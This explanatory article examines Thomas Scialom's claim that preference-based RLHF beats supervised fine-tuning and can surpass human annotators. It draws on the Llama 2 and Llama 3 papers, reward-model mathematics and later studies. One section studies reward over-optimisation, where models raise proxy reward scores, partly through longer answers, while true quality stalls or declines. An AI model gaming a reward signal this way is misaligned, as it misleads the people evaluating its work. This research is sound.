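# Thomas Scialom on why RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning and can exceed human annotators

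## What does Scialom claim, and what changed their mind?

Thomas Scialom is an AI researcher who led the development of Llama 2, the family of large language models that Meta released in July 2023, and then the post-training of Llama 3. Scialom previously worked on the language models BLOOM and Galactica and on Toolformer, a model that calls outside software. More recently, Scialom has worked on AI agents and is the last author of the benchmark paper *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026).

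In the Llama 2 paper and in interviews since, Scialom has argued that a company gets a better model by paying people to compare answers than to write them. Scialom also argues that a model trained on these comparisons can write better answers than those people can.

### Writing answers and choosing between them

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, which was two trillion tokens for Llama 2. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage. But a pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant with the help of annotators, who are paid to write example answers or compare the model's own.

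*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample prompt that asks for a poem to help the reader remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with one line for each. An annotator wrote five rhyming couplets in response, and a written answer like this is called a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on many pairs of prompts and demonstrations. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the Llama 2 team counted its errors only on the answer. The model therefore learns to reproduce what the annotator wrote.

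The annotator could have compared two poems instead, which is easier. Suppose the model writes two poems for the same prompt, and one stops rhyming at carbon and leaves out fluorine. The annotator reads both and picks the better one. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two poems, is one item of preference data. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from two variants of the model, and had to choose one. They also marked how strongly they preferred it on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

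A model cannot imitate a choice the way it imitates a poem, so developers use preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Meta built its reward models from copies of the chat model, replacing the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, training reduces the quantity

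−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen poem scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the rejected poem is a point ahead it is 1.31. Over many comparisons the scores come to follow the annotators' choices, and the reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

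Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) covers collecting preferences, fitting a reward model to them, and training the language model towards answers that score well. For the earlier versions of its chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples several answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model on it. Later the team added proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model as it generates. Annotators compared answers from the latest models every week, because a reward model is less accurate on kinds of answers missing from its training data.

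### Three statements of the claim

The argument first appeared in July 2023, in a passage of the Llama 2 paper headed "Beyond Human Supervision". The passage is a joint statement by a large team, with Scialom as last author and a corresponding author. Touvron and colleagues write that annotators vary widely in writing ability, and that a model fine-tuned on their work learns this variation, including the bad answers. Its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". With RLHF, they argue, the model may produce answers that even the best annotators would not have written, and people can still say which of two answers they prefer. They compare this to art, which many people can criticise but few can make.

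In *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM*, a Super Data Science Podcast interview released on 12 September 2023, Scialom roughly estimated that a model that imitates people will be great 5% of the time, middling half the time and sometimes wrong. RLHF, Scialom said, shifts the model's answers "toward even better than the best annotator you have".

Scialom gave the fullest version of the argument in July 2024 on Latent Space, an AI engineering podcast, for the release of Llama 3.1. This time Scialom used a medical example. Most diagnoses collected from doctors will be good, but some will be wrong, and a model trained to copy them will copy the mistakes too. Yet a doctor who sees two diagnoses can easily tell which is better. Scialom had recently posted two charts on Twitter to make the point, comparing ratings of physicians' and chatbots' answers to medical questions. The physicians' quality ratings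 formed roughly a bell curve, while the chatbots' clustered near the top. The charts fit the argument, but they show only how the chatbots performed after training, not which stage of training was responsible.

In both interviews, Scialom uses the example of a haiku about language models. Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that an hour's work on one would yield nothing. But Scialom can say which of two finished haiku is better, and so can "annotate data beyond my own skills at creating them", as Scialom put it in the later interview.

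Scialom's argument combines claims about cost, consistency and exceeding the annotators, and some are better supported than others. Comparing two poems almost certainly takes less time than writing one, but neither the paper nor the interviews give a price or time for either task. Cost alone would not have changed Scialom's ranking of the two methods. As Scialom described it in 2023, the initial view was that one used RLHF because written answers did not scale, but might still prefer written answers with an infinite budget.

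Touvron and colleagues say that people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them, but they report no measurement that compares the two tasks. On held-out pairs from the helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotator 80.7% of the time when the annotator had called one answer significantly better. When the annotator saw almost no difference, agreement fell to 54.7%, which is close to chance. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different. Comparisons are therefore a noisier signal when the answers are close in quality.

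Of the paper's claims, the one that a model can surpass its annotators has the least support. The paper posits that RLHF drives the superior writing of language models, but it cites two outside studies rather than an experiment of its own. Whether the claim is plausible depends on how repeated selection changes a model whose answers vary in quality.

When Latent Space asked whether RLHF also beats supervised fine-tuning for code, Scialom called that an open research question. A program can check code, so the natural approach would be to have people write correct solutions. Scialom still expected RLHF to do better in general, partly because it costs less and scales further, and described a compromise for Llama 3. When both of the model's answers are bad, the annotator corrects the better one by hand, which produces a demonstration. Scialom was sure of superhuman performance only for some kinds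 of writing, and did not know how far it extended to reasoning or knowledge.

### From 100,000 demonstrations to 1.4 million comparisons

When work on Llama 2 began in the months after ChatGPT came out, Scialom had an annotation budget of millions of dollars and was responsible for delivering a model that could compete with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The companies with good chatbots had not published their methods in detail, and Scialom told Latent Space that the team had no idea whether it needed 100,000 annotations, a million or ten million.

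Scialom has said that the field regarded human-written answers as the gold standard, and that training a model on its own outputs, with people merely ranking them, seemed "very weird and not really robust". According to Touvron and colleagues, many others on the project also preferred supervised annotation for its "denser signal". A demonstration gives the model a target at every token, whereas a comparison gives one judgment on two whole answers. Reinforcement learning also had a reputation for being unstable. Scialom therefore planned to buy another 100,000 demonstrations and add a little preference data, because everyone else was doing it.

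A few weeks in, the team compared the model's answers with the annotators' answers to the same prompts. Scialom says the model's were better most of the time. The first suspicion was that the annotators might be bad at the job, but Scialom looked into it and concluded that they weren't, and that the model was good.

Touvron and colleagues report that they examined 180 examples by hand, found the model's answers "often competitive" with the handwritten ones, and decided to put more of the annotation effort into preference comparisons. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and eventually had 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. For scale, the public set of helpfulness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic has 122,387. The team already had some reason to doubt that more demonstrations meant a better model, since its results had improved when it replaced millions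 of examples from outside datasets with several thousand carefully made ones.

The paper's "often competitive" is a weaker claim than Scialom's "most of the time the model was better", since a competitive answer can still lose, and the paper reports no win rate. Scialom made the stronger claim in an interview a year after publication, and also recalled needing about 10,000 demonstrations for Llama 2, well below the published figure. The paper is the more reliable source where it differs from Scialom's recollection.

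The model the team checked had gone through only SFT. If its answers were already about as good as the annotators', buying more demonstrations of the same standard would have added little, so it was reasonable to spend the money on comparisons instead. But the 180 examples couldn't show whether RLHF would do any better, because the check didn't include a model trained with RLHF. That evidence had to come later, from the models the team went on to train.

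Scialom's stronger recollection is also hard to reconcile with the theory it is supposed to illustrate. In the same interview, Scialom said of training on human outputs that "you cannot go beyond that". Yet the model Scialom recalled was trained on human outputs, without any RLHF, and beat the people who wrote them on most prompts. The passage in the paper avoids this problem by placing the cap at the most skilled annotators, since a model can beat a typical annotator while staying below the best one. The model had also learned from two trillion tokens before it was trained on the annotators' work.

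### What kind of skeptic

Scialom already saw the limits of imitation before 2023. In a 2022 doctoral thesis at Sorbonne University, *Natural Language Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Scialom argued that the standard way of training text generators has an inherent flaw. During training, the model always continues text written by a person, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, so errors accumulate. Scialom's doubt in 2023 was about whether to spend a large budget on having people choose between responses or write them, rather than about reinforcement learning in general.

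The doctoral work differed from RLHF in where the reward came from. Researchers at the time commonly trained summarisation systems to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that these systems raised their scores but produced worse text. To address this, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, proposed metrics that need no human-written summary. Training on these metrics gave better results than training on ROUGE, in both human and automatic evaluation.

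Scialom later joked to Latent Space that the doctoral papers would have been cited more if they had been labelled RLHF without the human in the loop. OpenAI's early work on RLHF had inspired the papers, but a university group could not pay for a steady supply of human judgements and had to simulate them. Scialom considers the algorithms and mathematics very similar, but says the earlier research did not include the idea of improving a model beyond its best annotators.

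### Reception

Nathan Lambert, who had built the RLHF team at the AI company Hugging Face before moving to the Allen Institute for AI, did the most to pass the argument on. In Latent Space's *The Origin and Future of RLHF*, an episode that preceded Scialom's, Lambert quoted the "shadowy field" sentence from the Llama 2 paper and said the paper read like the work of language researchers who had been skeptical and were surprised. He took it as a sign that RLHF had become "a real deal", but added that outsiders did not know what costs Meta had in mind when it called the method cheap. Like Scialom, Lambert had also observed on the podcast that people judge better than they create.

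Lambert also asked the question that led to Scialom's most quoted reply. Through the host, Lambert asked how much of the improvement in post-training Scialom attributed to RLHF and how much to instruction fine-tuning, and how Scialom prioritized them. Scialom checked that the question was about the two kinds of annotation, then answered, "100% to RLHF."

In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert reported this as a statement that Scialom would spend all of an alignment data budget on preferences. That is the sensible reading, because a claim that SFT contributes nothing would contradict Scialom's next few sentences. They explain that a pretrained model needs some instruction training before RLHF can start, and that for Llama 3 the team had Llama 2 generate the answers for that training instead of paying people to write them.

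Lambert thought too many researchers outside the big companies were working on ever larger sets of instructions, which the industry treated as a starting point. Although each comparison may be cheap, Meta was buying them in very large numbers, and the same post includes an estimate, based partly on rumour, that it had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1.

The recipe Scialom discusses has since changed. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning to 2022 and 2023. In their account, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning became the main component in 2025, and by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

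## How can choosing between answers make a model better than its teachers?

Scialom explained on the Super Data Science Podcast that a model that imitates an annotator copies the whole range of that person's answers, mistakes included. If the model answers the same prompt ten times, some answers will match the annotator's best work and others the worst. Occasionally the model will go "a bit beyond" and write something the annotator never would have. An annotator who can tell which answers are better can steer the model towards them.

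Training on comparisons makes the worst answers rarer first, because they lose almost every comparison. The next round starts from a model whose typical answers are better, so its best samples are better too. Touvron and colleagues plot the reward scores of successive versions of Llama 2's chat model, and low-scoring answers become rarer from one version to the next. This is the expected pattern, but the training was designed to raise those scores, so the plot alone can't show that the answers improved.

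### From choices to training

The ranking loss given earlier treats every choice alike. To make use of the annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer, the team subtracted a margin:

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m )

As before, r(x, y_c) and r(x, y_r) are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The margin m is large when the annotator rated one answer significantly better and small when the two were close. If the chosen answer leads by one point, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training widens the lead further. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. The scores affect the loss only through their difference, so adding five points to every score would not change it.

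Until the fourth RLHF version, the team used these scores only for rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model trains on its own best-scoring answers. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers, and the smaller ones learned from those selected. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems because it learned only from the second version's answers. The team fixed this by also training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

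After the fourth version, the team also applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to the model produced by rejection sampling. PPO generates only one answer per prompt and trains the model to maximise the reward score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed.

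The last step of rejection sampling fine-tuning is much like SFT, because the model again learns to reproduce given answers. In SFT a person usually writes those answers, while here the model writes them and some are kept based on a record of human choices. Scialom is therefore contrasting two kinds of human data more than two algorithms.

### A worked example

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a perfect judge picks the better of two answers, the chosen answer has an average quality of 0.56. That average rises to 1.54 for the best of 10 and 2.51 for the best of 100. The gain grows slowly because very good answers are rare.

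Real judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge's score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Each gain is multiplied by ρ, and the judge picks the better of two random answers with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. If ρ = 0, the judge is right half the time and its choices produce no gain.

Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with human choices on 63.2% of held-out pairs. GPT-4, which had no training for the task, agreed on 58.6%. The reward model's figure is an average over clear cases and near ties, and the example would also produce more errors when two answers are close. Purely as an illustration, if 63.2% were the reward model's accuracy about quality, ρ would be about 0.40. But annotators choose inconsistently, which lowers agreement even when the reward model is right. Agreement also overstates the model's accuracy where annotators share a mistaken taste.

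The rest of the score must come from something other than quality. If it all comes from one irrelevant trait, such as length, selection makes the answers longer as well as better.

| Average change, in standard deviations | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, with a perfect judge | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Quality, with a judge who is right 63.2% of the time | 0.23 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
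| Length, with the same imperfect judge | 0.52 | 1.41 | 2.30 |

Whether this beats the best annotator depends on how much the annotators differ. Suppose there are 20, their skill has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rest of the spread comes from each person's good and bad days. The best annotator would then average about 0.93. The answers picked by the imperfect judge exceed that average when it chooses from 100 answers but not from 10, while a perfect judge's picks exceed it easily with 10. This comparison is only with the best annotator's average, and that person's best work may still be better than the selected answers.

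Repeated rounds can take the model further. An answer three standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 740 samples. If training on the selected answers moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation, an answer that good turns up about once in 44. An answer that no annotator would have written can thus become fairly ordinary for the model. But this only works if the answers stay varied and the judge stays accurate. When a perfect judge picks the best of 10, the standard deviation of the picks falls from 1 to 0.59, which leaves less variation to select from in the next round. Touvron and colleagues could restore some variety by raising the temperature, which gives less likely words a better chance. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and after RLHF, 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for drawing 10 to 100 samples.

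The bell curve is a simplification, but there is some evidence that it's a good one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that optimising against a reward model behaves much like using noisy preferences to choose among random draws from a normal distribution. In place of human annotators, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They then trained much smaller reward models on those comparisons and used the smaller models to select answers.

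In their results, the gain grows roughly as the square root of log(M) or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the training allows. The formula fitted their data closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. If K is not the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%. More comparisons therefore bring steeply diminishing returns, at least when the judge is as consistent as theirs.

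### When the score rises and quality falls

In the example, picking the best of 100 answers raises length more than twice as much as quality. A team that looked only at the reward score would see a large improvement, but most of it would come from longer answers. Over-optimisation means pushing the score so far that quality stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they too let a large reward model define true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. For picking the best of n answers, the true gain followed

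R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of gain and β is how quickly the gain wears away. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and declines after that. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning the curve had a slightly different shape but also turned down. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, while reward models that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

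The worked example can't produce this decline as it stands. Gao and colleagues show that if the error in the score is normally distributed and independent of quality, it reduces the gain but never reverses it. One possible cause of the decline is that the irrelevant trait becomes harmful in large amounts. Suppose readers dislike answers of unusual length, and quality drops by 0.2 times the square of the distance from the average length. The imperfect judge's net gain then rises from 0.23 for the best of 2 to 0.33 for the best of 10, but falls to 0.09 for the best of 100.

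As precautions, the Llama 2 team used the KL penalty, collected new comparisons every week, and scored the answers with a second reward model, trained on public data, to see whether the two models' scores would diverge. They had not diverged by publication, and the reward scores also tracked the ratings of three human annotators. The KL penalty may matter less than it seems. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

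### Can a model that only imitates beat its teachers?

Scialom's remark that a model trained on human outputs cannot go beyond them is false if taken literally. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists several ways a model that imitates people can outperform them. The simplest is that people make different mistakes, and a model that gives the typical answer avoids most of them. People also tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a question about fish will sound like someone who studies fish. A model may also combine facts that no single person knew all of.

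Cunningham's specialisation argument suggests a possible drawback of SFT. A model trained on paid annotators' demonstrations learns to predict what they would write, and may give less weight to what specialists wrote in the pretraining data. Cunningham treats RLHF separately, as a way to use tacit knowledge. People can recognise a persuasive text without knowing how to produce one, and a model that predicts their judgements can search for texts they would rate highly. This is close to Scialom's argument, although in 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence that imitation had produced superhuman performance.

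Chess allows a cleaner test because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 without any reward signal, but only when they nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability.

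When a model samples moves exactly as often as its teachers played them, its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every teacher faces the same positions. Lowering the temperature changes the result because it makes the model favor the most likely move, which works like a majority vote. If many weak players blunder in different ways, each blunder gets few votes and the good move gets the most. The benefit came mainly from a small number of positions where one move mattered a lot.

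The vote works only if people make different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, failed to beat them, probably because better players choose more similar moves. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that mistakes have to differ, this time using invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. But real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a majority vote preserves a mistake that most people make.

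The Llama 2 paper's more careful claim, that the most skilled annotators set the cap, is therefore also too strong as a general rule. Averaging could help explain why the SFT model did so well in the 180-example check, but it probably helps less with the writing tasks Scialom has in mind. A chess position often has one best move that most votes can go to, but a thousand people asked for a haiku will write a thousand different ones, and the most typical is unlikely to be the best. Zhang and colleagues also say that their effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. But someone comparing answers can favour one because it is good, even if hardly anyone would have written it.

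### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

A reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from their comparisons. By the data processing inequality, processing those comparisons can't add information about the preferences behind them. A developer could skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, yet training a reward model first usually works better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

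The researchers compared two versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In offline DPO, the language model trained directly on human comparisons. In online DPO, the researchers first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom answers became a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same human comparisons, so the experiment didn't compare SFT with RLHF, or demonstrations with comparisons.

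Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less of the data. But they had also proved that the two routes should end at the same model in the ideal case where training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of preferences.

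Swamy and colleagues then went through the rival explanations:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** The labels on these samples come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they contain no new human judgement.
- **Online training stays closer to the starting model.** Both versions used the same penalty for moving away, and the gap remained.
- **Extra samples make the optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
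- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The researchers repeated the experiment with a narrow dataset, in which all the answers came from the SFT model. A round of online training still improved on offline DPO.
- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.** They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining.

The authors don't claim to have ruled all of these out, but they favour the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it, and a network may likewise need fewer examples to learn what makes a summary good than to learn to write one. On this view, the reward model first learns a fairly simple rule from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well by that rule, while offline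 training searches among all possible models.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers first tested two-word summaries, which need little planning, and online training added only about 1 percentage point. They then scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need to know that reference text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this measure, although further offline training still raised the score slightly, so the models had not reached a ceiling. The ROUGE-L result is more convincing because two-word summaries leave little room for any method to do better.

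Scialom points out that people find it easier to judge a haiku than to write one, while Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks may learn to judge from fewer examples than they need to learn to write. These gaps often occur together, but a quality that people recognise easily could still be hard for a reward model to learn. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents. They expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the language model could then learn what to write from the data alone.

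## Do experiments show RLHF beating supervised fine-tuning and surpassing annotators?

Scialom's argument leads to two predictions that need different experiments. If comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations, a team that spends equal sums on each should get the better model from the comparisons. If a model can surpass its annotators, judges who don't know the source should prefer its answers to the ones the annotators write. The first prediction could hold without the second, since an RLHF model might beat an SFT model while both write worse than people.

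### Comparisons on top of demonstrations

Early evidence on the first prediction comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team fine-tuned language models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Hired annotators compared pairs of summaries, and the team used about 65,000 of these comparisons to train reward models and improve the summarisers with reinforcement learning. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large with only supervised training, the figure was 43%.

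The RLHF models did better partly because they wrote longer summaries, which annotators tended to like. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, annotators still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those by Reddit users about 65% of the time.

The RLHF models started from the supervised ones and then used thousands of additional hours of annotator time, so the two methods did not have equal resources. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent similar hours on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Their result shows that annotators' comparisons greatly improved a model trained on free Reddit summaries, but not that the same hours spent on careful writing would have improved it less.

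In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the models' answers. Hired annotators, again serving as judges, preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. A separate group of annotators who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which makes it less likely that InstructGPT had only learned the quirks of its own annotators.

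Here too, RLHF had more data than SFT. The team had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so one prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Reinforcement learning also used about twelve times as much computing as SFT, although both used far less than pretraining.

Touvron and colleagues tracked how often each version of the Llama 2 chat model beat ChatGPT, from SFT through five versions of RLHF. By the third RLHF version, the model won more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. But the judges were Meta's own reward models, and the chat model had been trained to score higher on reward models like these. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the lead was smaller, though the latest version's win rate was still above 60%.

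Human raters were less favorable. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called a tie 31.5% of the time, so Llama 2 won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The raters compared Meta's model with its rivals, so the results don't show how much RLHF improved it. The RLHF versions also used more data, with over a million comparisons in addition to the demonstrations.

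All three projects changed the data and the training method together. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) kept the data fixed, using the same 100,000 prompts and example answers for either ordinary SFT or reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer received a reward based on how close it was in meaning to the example, with no preference data involved.

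On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, a 7-billion-parameter model won 26.34% of the time after this reinforcement learning and 21.01% after SFT. SFT followed by reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 30.73%. But with the other dataset Wang and colleagues tried, SFT alone scored higher than reinforcement learning alone on a coding test for all three of their base models.

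Part of the benefit that Scialom credits to comparisons may therefore come from training a model on its own answers. That would fit the argument in Scialom's doctoral thesis that a model trained only to continue human text is badly prepared to continue its own.

### Llama 3 with almost no human-written answers

By Llama 3, Scialom was confident enough to stop buying most demonstrations and have Llama 2 write the answers for the initial SFT. Scialom told Latent Space that human-written answers would have been worse. Scialom first said that Llama 3's post-training had "basically" no human-written answers, then qualified this to "almost" none.

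Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) supports the "almost". Most of the SFT data paired annotators' prompts with answers from the team's latest model. The model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best. The team added synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual examples. Meta considered it largely impractical to have people write examples for long documents, because the reading takes so long, so it used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write them.

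Each of Llama 3's six rounds of post-training included supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation, but Meta had mostly stopped paying people to write the answers. This was a production decision rather than an experiment, since Meta did not publish a matching Llama 3 trained on human demonstrations.

### Have the models outgrown people?

Touvron and colleagues cited two 2023 studies when they credited RLHF with language models' superior writing. One of them, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, tested labelling rather than writing. ChatGPT and crowd workers sorted tweets and news articles by features such as relevance, topic and stance. Measured against trained annotators' labels, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. If anything, this is awkward for Scialom's argument, because labelling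 is closer to judging, the part of the work Scialom wants people to do.

*Is ChatGPT Better than Human Annotators?*, by Huang, Kwak and An, did test some writing. ChatGPT briefly explained why tweets were implicitly hateful, and readers tended to find its explanations clearer than human-written ones. But this is a narrow test of writing ability. Both studies also used only the finished ChatGPT, so they can't show that RLHF was responsible.

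Scialom's own example has the same problem. The charts he posted came from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, which Ayers, Poliak and colleagues published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2023. They took 195 questions that a verified physician had answered on a public Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Licensed health professionals then compared the answers without knowing who had written them, and each question received three evaluations.

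| Evaluators' verdict | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Quality good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time. But isolating the effect of RLHF would have required answers to the same questions from the same model before RLHF, and OpenAI had not released that version. The physicians were also volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, not the people who had trained ChatGPT. Their answers averaged 52 words to ChatGPT's 211, which left less room for information and sympathy.

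Beating a human-written text means little if that text is weak. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate summaries from a standard collection of news articles. The human-written summaries averaged 5.54 out of 7, while the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, averaged 6.23. The team then examined 20 cases in which the copied sentences had won by a wide margin. In 13 of them, the human summary left out a key point, often because its author expected readers to have seen the headline.

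A tougher test uses skilled writers who are trying hard. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight readers with MFA training judged the passages without knowing which came from people. They preferred the human writers when the researchers only prompted the chatbots, but preferred the AI after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's books. Detection software flagged 97% of the passages from prompting as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

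This result is hard to reconcile with a simple ranking of RLHF above SFT. The chatbots had already gone through preference training, but expert readers didn't rate their writing above that of expert writers until after more supervised fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning data came from prizewinning authors, which is very different from 100,000 demonstrations by paid annotators. The model also beat only other imitators of those authors, not the authors it had learned from.

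College-educated general readers favoured the fine-tuned AI by a wider margin than the MFA-trained readers did. Training a model on general readers' comparisons may therefore produce writing that pleases them but disappoints experts, even if every annotator does the job well.

### Code and the correction of bad answers

For code, Scialom first thought of having people write correct solutions, but still preferred RLHF, partly because of cost. Scialom told Latent Space that people also make mistakes when they write code, and that they have preferences about it. For example, one correct program can be much easier to read than another.

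Comparisons fail, though, when the model can't solve the problem. If it writes two programs and both crash, an annotator can pick the one that is closer to working, but that choice doesn't give the model an example of a program that runs. If a correct answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts, the annotator will almost never see one. Scialom's compromise is to have the annotator correct the better program by hand. This is meant to get the model out of the "local minimum" by giving it an answer it would hardly ever have found by itself.

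*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a broader use of the same idea. After choosing an answer, annotators could improve it by editing it or prompting the model to revise it. The team then ranked the edited answer first, the chosen answer second, and the rejected answer third, so a correction could serve as preference data as well as a demonstration.

Since that interview, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has changed how developers train models for code and mathematics, where they now choose mainly between buying demonstrations and building good tests. In RLVR, the model writes an answer, and a program runs tests on the code or compares the final result with a known solution. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy or decide which of two attempts is better. Like Scialom's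 argument, RLVR still depends on checking an answer being easier than producing one.

### Two results from 2026

Recent experiments give conflicting results on how much reinforcement learning adds once good demonstrations are available. In May 2026, Dash, Clavier and colleagues reported a result in favour of reinforcement learning in *Soft-SVeRL*. They wanted to extend RLVR to requests that no simple test covers completely, such as a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A language model turns each request into a checklist, a second model checks the answer against it, and the reward is the share of items satisfied.

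The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Its score rose from 73.89% to 84.20%. They also fine-tuned the same starting model on answers from a 120-billion-parameter model, and that version scored 81.93%. The 2.3-point lead is small, about a dozen prompts if each counts once.

The two methods differed more in their side effects. Although neither method's training data contained mathematics, SFT lowered the score on the MATH500 benchmark from 87.60% to 83.60%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.60%. Dash and colleagues suggest that SFT overwrites other skills by forcing a model to match particular answers, whereas reinforcement learning leaves unchanged whatever the reward doesn't penalise.

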